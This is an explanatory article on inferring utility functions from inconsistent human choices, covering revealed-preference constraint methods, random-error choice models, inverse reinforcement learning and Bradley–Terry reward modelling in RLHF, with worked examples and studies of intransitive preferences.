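# Learning a utility function from inconsistent human choices: random error or competing valuation systems?

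## Why do inconsistent choices make a utility function hard to learn?

Utility learning means inferring how much a person wants each possible outcome from the choices they make. Economists have done this for decades, mostly to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists took it up in earnest around 2000, hoping to build machines that could pursue goals nobody had managed to write down as a formula. Both fields usually assume that one fixed set of wants lies behind all of a person's choices. But real choices contradict one another, which can make a method that takes this assumption literally not just less accurate but unable to learn anything.

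### Utilities, choices and the inverse problem

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that a consistent chooser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Most options have more than one possible outcome, so we calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

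Suppose a commuter can cycle to work or take the bus. A dry ride has utility 1, a wet ride 0 and the bus 0.7. On a morning with a 20 percent chance of rain, cycling has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the commuter cycles. At a 40 percent chance, the expected utility of cycling falls to 0.6, so the commuter takes the bus. Doubling all the utilities, or adding five to each, would change none of these choices, so an analyst can fix two of them at 0 and 1.

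Nobody can look up a person's utilities, and asking for them is slow. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2000) worked with preferences about prenatal testing, where an outcome combines the test, its accuracy, the health of the fetus, a possible miscarriage and the chance of a later pregnancy. There were 108 outcomes, or 66 without the very unlikely ones, and interviewers got through about ten an hour. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

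The alternative is revealed preference, the principle that someone who takes A when B was also available shows that they want A at least as much as B. This reverses the usual problem in decision theory, which is to find the best choice given the utilities. *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2004) describes the inverse problem as finding a utility function that explains the observed choices, given a model of the situation in which the person made them.

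When one choice leads to another, researchers use a few more terms. A state is the situation a person is in, an action is something the person can do there, and a reward is a number attached to taking that action in that state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In the standard model, the person chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Ng and Russell (*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, 2000) gave algorithms for recovering the reward from the behaviour. The largest application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

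Even perfectly consistent choices don't determine a unique utility function. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. A sensible extra assumption can rule out this solution when choices are consistent, but when they are inconsistent it may be the only one that fits.

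### Four kinds of inconsistency

People give different answers to the same question. Someone might order soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday from the same menu. In *Stochastic choice and preferences*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked participants the same question several times in a row and told them it was being repeated. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that 71 percent still changed their answers. Carelessness does not seem to explain most of this, because 79 percent said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had switched deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. People may rationalize their choices in hindsight, but the finding makes it hard to treat every changed answer as a mistake.

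Preferences can also run in a cycle. Suppose a tenant prefers flat A to flat B because A has lower rent, B to C because B is larger, and C to A because C is closer to work. No utility function fits these preferences, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A). The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function on which more is always better can account for a shopper's purchases at different prices if and only if the preferences they reveal contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

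Choices can also depend on framing or context. For example, a shopper buys mince labelled "90 percent lean" but not the same mince labelled "10 percent fat". An analyst could make these choices consistent by treating the two packs as different outcomes, but the utility function would then rank labels as well as meat, and most people would not recognise it as a description of what they want to eat.

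Finally, choices reverse over time. On Sunday a person books a gym class for Friday evening, but on Friday the same person stays on the sofa. Nothing about the class has changed except how soon it is. If each day of delay reduced the value of every reward by the same factor, the class and the sofa would gain value in the same proportion as Friday approached, so the person's preference between them could not reverse.

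These inconsistencies have different causes, but mathematically they are all cycles. Two opposite answers to the same question form a cycle of length two (A over B, B over A). A framing effect or a reversal over time also forms one when the analyst leaves the label or the date out of the description.

### Turning choices into inequalities

*Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit, 2001) turned revealed preference into a procedure for learning utilities. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student report from Aalborg University supervised by Nielsen, explains and extends the procedure. The method assumes that the observer knows the options and the probabilities, and that the person maximises expected utility. Each observed choice then yields a linear inequality in which the expected utility of the chosen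 option is at least that of every alternative.

For the commuter, the dry ride still has utility 1 and the soaking 0, and b is the unknown utility of the bus. The commuter cycles when the chance of rain is 20 percent, so 0.8 ≥ b, and takes the bus when it is 40 percent, so b ≥ 0.6. These two choices place b between 0.6 and 0.8, and a third, at a 30 percent chance of rain, would halve that range. With more unknown outcomes, the possible utility functions form a space with one dimension for each unknown utility. Each inequality rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary in that space, and the utility functions that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible region.

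When a person makes a sequence of decisions, the method starts with the last one and writes down its inequalities. It then treats the choice observed there as certain and moves back one decision. Usually the observer has not seen what the person would do in every situation that might arise later. For those gaps, Chajewska and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the expected utility and loosen the inequality to match. This keeps the true utility function inside the region, but it also lets in some functions that do not fit the person's behaviour.

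To pick one function from the region, Chajewska and colleagues use a prior, a probability distribution set in advance that gives common utility functions more weight than rare ones. They choose a function in the region that has high probability under the prior. Chajewska and Koller had already shown how to build such a prior from a database of other people's utilities, by sorting the population into groups and fitting a bell curve to each. If the prior for the bus peaks at 0.65, the method picks 0.65. If it peaks at 0.5, which the choices have ruled out, the likeliest remaining value is 0.6, at the edge of the region. The Aalborg students had earlier developed a version without a prior, which takes the centre of the largest sphere that fits in the region; for the commuter that gives 0.7. The same two mornings therefore support at least three answers, which differ only because of what the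 analyst assumed beforehand. This is tolerable because all three predict the observed choices and disagree only about mornings when the chance of rain is between 30 and 40 percent.

### Nine choices out of ten

Suppose a person chooses between A and B ten times in apparently identical circumstances and picks A nine times. Nine of the choices each imply u(A) > u(B), and the other implies u(B) > u(A). No utility function satisfies both constraints, so the feasible region is empty and the method can't return one.

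Weakening the inequalities to allow ties makes them consistent. The nine choices of A then require u(A) ≥ u(B) and the one choice of B requires u(B) ≥ u(A), so u(A) = u(B). This is the trivial utility function, which gives every outcome the same number. Any choice is a best choice for someone who is indifferent, so this function fits every possible choice but can't predict which one the person will make.

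The method ignores how often the person chose each option. Nine copies of an inequality constrain the utilities no more than one copy does, so the method would assign A and B equal utility even if the person had chosen A 999 times and B once. Yet the count is good evidence of a preference. An indifferent person who chose by tossing a fair coin would have only about a 1 percent chance (11 in 1,024) of taking A at least nine times out of ten. Anyone who watched the ten choices would bet on A for the eleventh, but the method cannot favor A because it treats the two options as equal.

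A stray choice can also spoil comparisons that it did not directly involve. Suppose that the commuter, one distracted morning, cycles despite a 50 percent chance of rain. With the dry ride and the soaking fixed at 1 and 0, the new inequality 0.5 ≥ b contradicts b ≥ 0.6, and there is no solution. So free those two numbers as well, and write d for the dry ride and s for the soaking. The three mornings then give:

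- 0.8d + 0.2s ≥ b (cycled at 20 percent)
- b ≥ 0.6d + 0.4s (took the bus at 40 percent)
- 0.5d + 0.5s ≥ b (cycled at 50 percent)

The first two together require d ≥ s, and the last two require s ≥ d, so d = s and b must equal both. Under this method, one odd morning therefore implies that the commuter does not mind getting soaked.

Hansen and colleagues insist on strict inequalities because weak ones can never exclude the trivial function, in which all utilities are equal. The probabilities on each side of an inequality add up to one, so equal utilities make the two sides equal. Strict inequalities exclude the trivial function, but if they contradict each other, no function satisfies them. When the data contain a cycle, as they generally do in practice, the analyst must therefore choose between getting no function and getting a useless one. Nielsen and Jensen call the assumption of consistency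 "rarely valid" in real decision problems, and Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010) repeat this judgement in their review of the field, *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams*.

Throwing out the tenth choice and keeping the other nine depends on an assumption about why the tenth differed. It might have been a slip, a deliberate change for variety, or the one time the person wasn't in a hurry and thought about it.

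### Random error or systematic error

There are two main ways to keep the idea of a true utility function while admitting that people depart from it. One treats the departures as random error, and Nielsen and Jensen built two algorithms on that assumption. The other treats them as systematic, with a repeatable cause such as a false belief or impatience. GreaterWrong's *Utility extraction*, an online reference entry, describes one version, in which Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm attribute the departures to valuation systems in the brain other than the deliberate one. Random errors tend to cancel out as observations accumulate, but systematic errors continue to bias the estimate in the same direction, so a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

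Designers of AI systems face this choice because many of them train models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns a reward function from the comparisons, and developers train the first model to score well on it. Annotators make mistakes, so developers typically model them as "noisily rational" (*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, 2026), meaning that they usually but not always prefer the better output. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that real mistakes often lean in one direction. Their example is a well-known puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about Linda, a former philosophy student with a history of activism. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that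 she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hiring more annotators would not fix this error, so the reward model would learn it, and the system trained on that model could reproduce or even amplify it.

Attitudes to risk make the problem subtler because an error can look like a value. People tend to give rare catastrophes more weight than their probability warrants. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) hypothesizes that an algorithm that assumes expected utility will wrongly attribute this extra weight to how bad the catastrophe is. The hypothesis has not yet been tested on human subjects. Someone who takes a long detour to avoid a one-in-a-million accident may dread the accident that much, or may be treating the odds as though they were one in a thousand. A machine acting on the person's behalf should take the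 detour in the first case and probably not in the second.

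## How do algorithms learn utilities by treating inconsistency as random?

An algorithm can't learn from someone who picks A over B nine times out of ten if it treats every choice as an inequality that must hold. Instead, it usually assigns each choice a probability. It calculates how likely the observed choices would be under each candidate utility function and favours the candidates that make them most likely. A stray choice then counts against a candidate without ruling it out. The algorithm needs a formula that turns utilities into choice probabilities, and several exist because chance can enter a decision in more than one place.

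### Slips, misjudgements and changing tastes

One possibility is that people know what they want and occasionally slip. A tremble model sets a slip rate ε, somewhere below one half, and applies it to every choice between two options:

P(better option) = 1 − ε and P(worse option) = ε

Someone with a slip rate of 5 percent picks the wrong option one time in twenty, whether choosing a biscuit or a house.

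It may be more realistic to suppose that people misjudge how good the options are. The model then adds a random error to each option's utility, and the person takes whichever total is higher:

choose A if u(A) + error(A) > u(B) + error(B)

Mistakes are now common when the options are close and rare when they are far apart. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked with bell-curve errors in the 1920s. In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, reached a similar model from a different starting point. Luce gave each option a positive "strength" and set the probability of choosing it equal to its share of the total. If an option's strength is exp(β × its utility), Luce's rule becomes Boltzmann choice:

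P(A) = exp(β u(A)) / [exp(β u(A)) + exp(β u(B))]

When the rationality parameter β is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option. As β grows, the person picks the better option more often. The same formula follows from adding random errors to the utilities, if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method. In a later account for Access Magazine, he credited Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, but he attributed the probabilities to differences in people's tastes rather than to mistakes. As one option gets more expensive, people with different tastes switch away from it at different prices.

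A random-preference model applies the same thought to a single person, who draws a new utility function for each choice and takes the best option under it:

P(A) = the probability that the drawn function has u(A) > u(B)

In a model with many utility functions, someone who orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday wanted different things on the two days, and neither choice was a mistake. Ryan (2019) distinguishes these models from ones in which people imperfectly maximise a single utility function. Only the single-function models contain a true utility function for an algorithm to recover.

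The commuter from the previous section shows how far the formulas can disagree. A dry ride still has utility 1 and a wet one 0. Give the bus a utility of 0.65 in the tremble and Boltzmann models, and in the random-preference model let it fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8 each morning with equal probability. The chance that the commuter cycles is then:

| Chance of rain | Tremble (ε = 0.1) | Boltzmann choice (β = 10) | Random preference |
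|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| 40% | 10% | 38% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 8% | 0% |

Taking the bus when there is no chance of rain is an ordinary slip in the tremble model and a rare one under Boltzmann choice. It is impossible in this random-preference model, so even one such morning would leave the analyst with no explanation, as a contradiction did in the constraint method. In *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, Wilcox (2008) compared five models of the chance component and argued that each is a separate hypothesis that data can often test. The comparison suggested that picking the right model of chance may matter more for predicting choices than picking the right theory of utility.

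When the unknown quantity is a person's attitude to risk, adding errors to utilities can produce a model in which a more cautious person chooses the safe option much less often. Apesteguia and Ballester show this for the standard models in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. Suppose someone chooses between £40 for certain and a coin toss that pays £100 or £10. A common family of utility functions for money is x^(1−r)/(1−r), where a higher r means more aversion to risk. With β = 10, a person with r = 1 (where the function becomes a logarithm) takes the sure £40 about 91 percent of the time. A person with r = 2 takes it 57 percent of the time, and one with r = 3 barely more than 50 percent. This happens because a higher r flattens the utility curve at these amounts, which shrinks the gap between the options while the errors stay the same size. An analyst who observes 57 percent could therefore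 explain it by r = 2 or by r of about 0.65, which are quite different attitudes to risk. A model that draws r itself at random avoids the problem, because shifting the draws towards caution can only make the safe option more likely to be chosen.

### What nine choices out of ten reveal

Under Boltzmann choice, the odds of picking A over B are exp(β × [u(A) − u(B)]). The person picked A nine times and B once, so the best-fitting odds are nine to one, and

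u(A) − u(B) = ln 9 / β

which is about 2.2 when β = 1. For the person who chose A 999 times and B once, the gap would be 6.9. The count now matters, as it should, and the tie that the inequalities forced on the analyst has disappeared. Still, ten choices determine the gap only loosely: a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.1 to 4.3.

A tremble model fitted to the same ten choices gives a slip rate of 10 percent and ranks A above B, but it doesn't show whether A is slightly or enormously better. A random-preference model gives only the share of draws in which A wins. The estimated gap of 2.2 depends on both the choices and the assumption that mistakes become rarer, at a particular rate, as the difference in utility grows. Under Boltzmann choice, the analyst infers how strongly someone prefers A from how often they make mistakes, so perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order. If the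 person had picked A all ten times, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and the analyst would need a prior to keep the estimate finite.

The scale of the utilities also cannot be determined from choices, however much data there is. β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The same probabilities imply a utility gap of 2.2 if β is 1, and 0.22 if β is 10. The analyst has to fix the scale by convention, either by setting β to 1 or by giving two outcomes the utilities 0 and 1 and estimating β.

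Within one person's choices, this is mostly harmless. Suppose the person also picks B over C three times out of four. That gap is ln 3 / β, which is half the gap between A and B whatever β is. The model also makes a testable prediction that the odds of A over C are 9 × 3 = 27 to one, a probability of about 96 percent. A tremble model can't fit both of the original pairs, since its single slip rate would have to be both 10 and 25 percent. The comparison and the prediction both assume that β is the same across pairs. If the person is more careless about B and C, the gaps can't be compared this way.

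The convention affects comparisons between people. Suppose Ann picks A over B nine times out of ten and Ben does so six times out of ten. If both are assigned the same β, the estimated utility gap between A and B is less than a fifth as large for Ben as for Ann. But Ben might care about the difference just as much as Ann and choose more carelessly, and an analyst could not tell which is true from any number of further choices between A and B. Anyone who wants to add or compare their utilities therefore has to assume something about how carelessly each of them chooses.

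### Nielsen and Jensen's algorithms

Nielsen and Jensen treated inconsistent choices as random errors when learning utilities in influence diagrams. An influence diagram represents a decision problem with decision nodes for the person's choices, chance nodes for things the person does not control, and utility nodes for what the person gains or loses. In the commuter's diagram, an arrow from the forecast to the decision means that the commuter sees the forecast before choosing, and arrows from the weather and the decision lead to the utility node. Each chance node has a table of probabilities.

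Hansen and colleagues explain how to solve such a diagram. The solver works backwards from the last decision, as the constraint method does. At each decision it averages over everything the person will not know when making it, and takes the best option for each situation the person might be in. For two decisions D₁ and D₂, the maximum expected utility is

Σ(I₀) max(D₁) Σ(I₁) max(D₂) Σ(I₂) P × V

where I₀ stands for what the person learns before the first decision, I₁ for what comes to light between the two, and I₂ for what stays hidden until after the second. P is the joint probability of the chance events given the decisions, and V is the total utility. A designer who uses the diagram to give advice knows both P and V. In utility learning, V is missing, and the decisions that the person actually made take its place as data.

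Nielsen and Jensen offer two algorithms for finding a V that need not make every observed decision optimal. One uses batch learning, which processes a whole set of observations at once. The other focuses on adaptation and suits a person whose preferences change over time.

The ten choices between A and B show why the distinction matters. Under Boltzmann choice, a batch estimate of the utility gap is 2.2 whether the single B came first or last. A simple adaptive scheme (an illustration, not their algorithm) would reduce the weight of old observations by, say, 20 percent with each new choice. If B came first, it has almost no weight by the tenth choice, and the estimated gap is about 3.5. If B came last, it has full weight, and the estimated gap is about 1.2. Faster fading lets the estimate catch up sooner with a real change of mind, but also makes it fluctuate more when there hasn't been one.

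It can be hard to tell why a person's behaviour has changed. Hansen and colleagues imagine a bus driver who stays up late to watch football on Monday night and drives differently on Tuesday. A model that includes traffic, weather and passenger numbers, but not sleep, will detect the change but not its cause. They distinguish between gradual drift, sudden switches and isolated faulty observations, and designed separate rules for each.

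In their experiments, Nielsen and Jensen found that both algorithms were tractable and converged towards the true utility function even with very small sets of observations. Measuring this convergence requires knowing the true utility function beforehand, which suggests that the decision makers were simulated. Success in such a test shows that the algorithms can correct the kind of errors they assume, but not whether people make that kind of error.

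### Were these the first such algorithms?

In the 1970s, McFadden developed conditional logit analysis, which is Boltzmann choice with utilities that depend on each option's measurable attributes. The Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden* mentions its use in forecasting how many people would ride public transport. By 1976 there was enough work for McFadden to survey the field in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, including Luce's model and the statistics of estimating choice probabilities. The online reference entry *Utility extraction* credits Nielsen and Jensen with being the first to describe algorithms that can take inconsistent behaviour into account, but taken literally, this is wrong by about thirty years.

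Those models mostly describe populations, so the inconsistency in them could come from differences between people. *Inferring Preferences in Multiple Criteria Decision Analysis Using a Logistic Regression Model* (1984) instead models a single decision maker who answers questions interactively and whose preferences may contain inconsistencies, such as cycles. The method makes the probability of choosing one option over another a logistic function of their attributes. It finds the weights by maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the observed answers most probable. An earlier interactive procedure by Stanley Zionts and Jyrki Wallenius did not handle inconsistent answers satisfactorily.

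Suppose each flat has its own utility, and a tenant prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A. If the tenant makes each choice once, the most likely utilities are equal because the three choices cancel out. If the tenant instead chooses A over B nine times and makes the other two choices once each, the best fit with β = 1 puts A about 2.4 above B, with C halfway between them. The method then ranks the flats even though the choices still form a cycle.

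In 1987 the economist John Rust also applied the same logit errors to sequential decisions, estimating the costs behind a maintenance manager's choices of when to replace bus engines. Nielsen and Jensen may well have been the first in influence-diagram research to relax the consistency assumption of the constraint methods, since a review of influence diagrams by Bielza and colleagues cites only them for doing so. But the idea that a true utility function lies behind noisy choices was already old.

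### People who plan noisily

Inverse reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty over longer sequences of decisions. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied Boltzmann choice to each step. For a given reward function, let Q*(s, a) be the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. The probability of the action is then

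P(a in state s) ∝ exp(α × Q*(s, a))

where α plays the part of β. Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the observer's confidence in the person's ability to choose well. They explicitly set aside people who try random actions at a fixed rate in order to explore, which would be a kind of tremble.

This person may err now but, oddly, values each action as though no further errors will follow, and so would take a short cut along a cliff edge. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent variant that calculates the values on the assumption that later choices will also be noisy. The paper also mentions a deeper justification for Boltzmann choice, as the best policy for someone who starts out indifferent between the actions and can spend only limited effort on finding out which are good. On that reading, β measures the effort available.

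Ramachandran and Amir infer rewards from actions by multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions, which assumes that the person's policy stays the same throughout, and then multiplying by a prior over reward functions. The prior can favour reward functions in which most states have negligible reward, or, for a task with a goal, those in which a few states have high reward and the rest low. The result is a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the behaviour. A distribution suits the problem because many reward functions can explain the same actions. An observer acting on the person's behalf does not need to pick one of them, because Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average reward function under the posterior.

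Nobody can compute that average directly for a sizeable problem, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step it proposes a small change to the current reward function. It accepts the change if the posterior probability rises. If the probability falls, it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Over time the walk visits each region about in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of the visited functions is the estimate. Working out Q* for each new proposal takes the most computation. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, saves time by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when the new rewards make some other action better.

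They tested it on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, using two sorts of simulated agent. One learned by trial and error and stopped slightly short of the best policy. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the estimated rewards, and the policies based on them, were substantially closer to the truth than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither agent followed Boltzmann choice, and the short-sighted one made systematic mistakes, so the method evidently tolerates some mismatch between its assumptions and the agent's behavior. However, both agents were fairly close to optimal, so their mistakes were less likely to distort the estimates.

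Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, called the choice of likelihood ad hoc and "probably the weakest point" of the approach. In proper Boltzmann choice, an action's probability depends on its value relative to those of the alternatives. PolicyWalk samples from a formula that treats the sum over alternatives as a constant, although that sum changes with the rewards. A reward function can therefore score well by assigning high value to everything the person did, even if it values the alternatives just as highly.

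Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis again considered alternative reward functions, and also stopped treating the rationality parameter β as known. Their algorithm proposes a reward function and a value of β together, and keeps or rejects the pair according to how well it explains the actions. The scale problem remains, because the actions depend only on the product of β and the rewards, so the split between them depends on the priors. This often does not matter, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best. In simulated mazes and random decision problems, with agents ranging from erratic to nearly perfect, the algorithm found policies that were significantly better than the agents' own, judged by the agents' rewards, whereas copying the agents' behaviour would have reproduced their mistakes.

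### Noise over whole routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the noise from single actions to whole paths. They describe each path by a list of features, such as miles of motorway and the number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the observed behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues take the one with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out distribution that still matches those averages, so that it favours no path without a reason in the data. That distribution has the form

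P(path) ∝ exp(reward of the path)

at least when actions have certain outcomes, as turning a corner does. (For uncertain outcomes they use an approximation.) Learning then proceeds by adjusting the weights. If the observed drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorway goes up, and the adjustments stop when predicted and observed features agree.

Maximum entropy and step-by-step noise give different predictions when routes branch. Suppose a driver can take a road that leads straight to the destination or one that soon splits in two, and all three routes are equally good. If the noise enters at each junction, the direct route gets a probability of 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count this as an advantage, because junction-by-junction noise can make the best route less likely than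 a worse one. However, if the two branches differ only in which side of a small park they pass, most people would say that there are really two routes, and a model that counts three will overestimate how many drivers take the road that splits. The economist Gérard Debreu raised essentially this objection to Luce's rule in 1960.

For data, they collected satellite positioning records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. After discarding about 30 percent of the trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy, they fitted the models to a fifth of the remainder and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict the route from the start and the destination:

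| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (no noise model) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The two probabilistic models beat the maximum-margin model, which looks for rewards that make the observed routes better than all others by a clear margin and does worse when no such rewards exist. Maximum entropy's advantage over junction-by-junction noise is statistically significant but only 1.5 percentage points of route distance. Including noise in the model seems to have mattered more here than where the noise enters.

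The taxi study also shows how researchers handle the scale problem. Its formula has no β, which amounts to setting it to 1, so the raw weights have no natural unit. Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds by setting the weight on motorway driving to match a speed of 65 miles an hour. Each extra road segment then counted the same as 1.4 seconds of driving. They also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers. If some drivers hated left turns and others didn't mind them, the fitted model would show a mild shared dislike plus noise, even if no individual driver behaved randomly.

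### Human comparisons and language models

Developers of language models now use the same assumption on a much larger scale. When they train a reward model on people's comparisons, they usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, then

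P(an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is Boltzmann choice with two options and β fixed at 1. ApXML's course page *Reward model training objectives* presents it as the standard approach. The Manning edition of Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject calls reward models "core to the modern approach" and begins its chapter on them with Bradley–Terry training.

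Training penalises the reward model by −log of the probability it gave to each answer that annotators preferred. Suppose nine annotators prefer answer A and one prefers B. If the model scores the two equally, the average penalty is 0.69. If it scores A higher by 5, the penalty for each of the nine majority votes is almost zero, but the penalty for the single vote for B is about 5, and the average is 0.51. The average is lowest, at 0.33, when the gap is 2.2, which is ln 9 again. The vote for B keeps the model from giving A too high a probability, but A still scores higher.

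In practice, a reward model's training data rarely includes ten votes on the same pair. The model is a neural network that gives similar scores to similar answers, so it pools the evidence from many comparisons that each occur once. If one annotator in ten chooses differently from the rest, the formula assigns the same score gap whether that annotator made a mistake or really wants something different. Score levels are also arbitrary, because adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt changes no comparison between them. Comparisons within prompts therefore don't by themselves show that a high-scoring answer to one question is better than a lower-scoring answer to another.

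In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert raises another problem with treating each label as an independent draw. Annotators label many examples in a row, and their preferences can shift as they go. In the same chapter, Lambert notes that the literature on training language models from human feedback seldom mentions the closely related field of inverse reinforcement learning. Lambert attributes this to the engineering path developers took to reach a stable method, and considers it a reason to compare the two more closely.

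## When is it safe to treat inconsistency as random?

Unlike systematic errors, random errors tend to cancel out as choices accumulate. An algorithm that treats systematic errors as random still settles on the utilities that best fit the choices under its model, but these may be quite different from the person's utilities.

Suppose the commuter always believes rain is ten percentage points more likely than forecast, but otherwise follows the Boltzmann model with β = 10. The true utility of the bus is 0.65. When the forecast is 20 percent, cycling seems worth 0.7 to the commuter instead of 0.8. An analyst who assumes the commuter believes the forecast will infer from this reluctance to cycle that the bus has a utility of 0.75. After 100 mornings on which the choice was close, the analyst's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.79. After 10,000 such mornings, it runs from 0.746 to 0.754,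 so more data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong value. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the error, because the biased belief and the higher bus utility predict exactly the same choices.

The danger of treating inconsistency as random depends on how much of it is random and on how inaccurate the estimated utilities become when some of it isn't.

### Can a cycle be random?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles with a predictable direction. Harvard students chose between five gambles, a to e. Gamble a gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1 in 24, so e gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a black sector on a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard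 to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but to notice e's better odds and choose it over a. These students would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

Eight of the 18 students in a preliminary session showed signs of the pattern, and they returned for five weekly sessions. Each chose 20 times between every pair, with other gambles mixed in so that the repeats were hard to remember. One student chose gamble a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. Six of the eight had majority preferences that ran in a cycle, and the result was statistically significant for five of them. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, whereas random errors should have produced cycles in both directions. One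 student described using almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, did not think so but was not sure.

Tversky picked these students because they were prone to cycles, and he built the gambles to cause them. He wanted to know whether reliable cycles could occur, not how common they are. In a shorter test with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles. Only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight did when he cut the steps in the prize to 10 cents.

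A majority cycle rules out Boltzmann choice and the tremble model, because under both of them a person picks the option with the higher utility more than half the time. It doesn't rule out a random-preference model, in which the person's ranking is consistent at every moment but can change between moments. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of the places on offer. The adviser teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. By distance, the three places rank A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the weeks the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. These totals form a cycle even though the adviser picks the nearest place every day.

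Changing rankings can't explain every pattern, however. Whenever z ranks above x, a consistent ranking must also put y above x or z above y. The first therefore can't happen more often than the other two put together, which means that

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

For the adviser the sum is exactly 1. If someone picks x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 90 percent of the time, and x over z only 70 percent of the time, the sum is 1.1, so no mixture of consistent rankings fits, even though the majority choices contain no cycle. Tversky's student chose a over d 45 percent of the time, d over e 85 percent, and a over e 15 percent, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. This is also above the limit, but with only 20 choices per pair the sum has a standard error of about 0.16, so the excess alone is weak evidence.

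Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. In the data sets they tested, violations of the inequality occurred about as often as false alarms would at the usual 5 percent significance level. They also showed that counting cycles, as many earlier studies had done, is a poor measure of inconsistency. If someone's pairwise choices follow a ranking of 102 objects, numbered in order from 0 to 101, except for one reversed pair, the choices contain one cycle when that pair is 0 and 2 but 100 cycles when it is 0 and 101.

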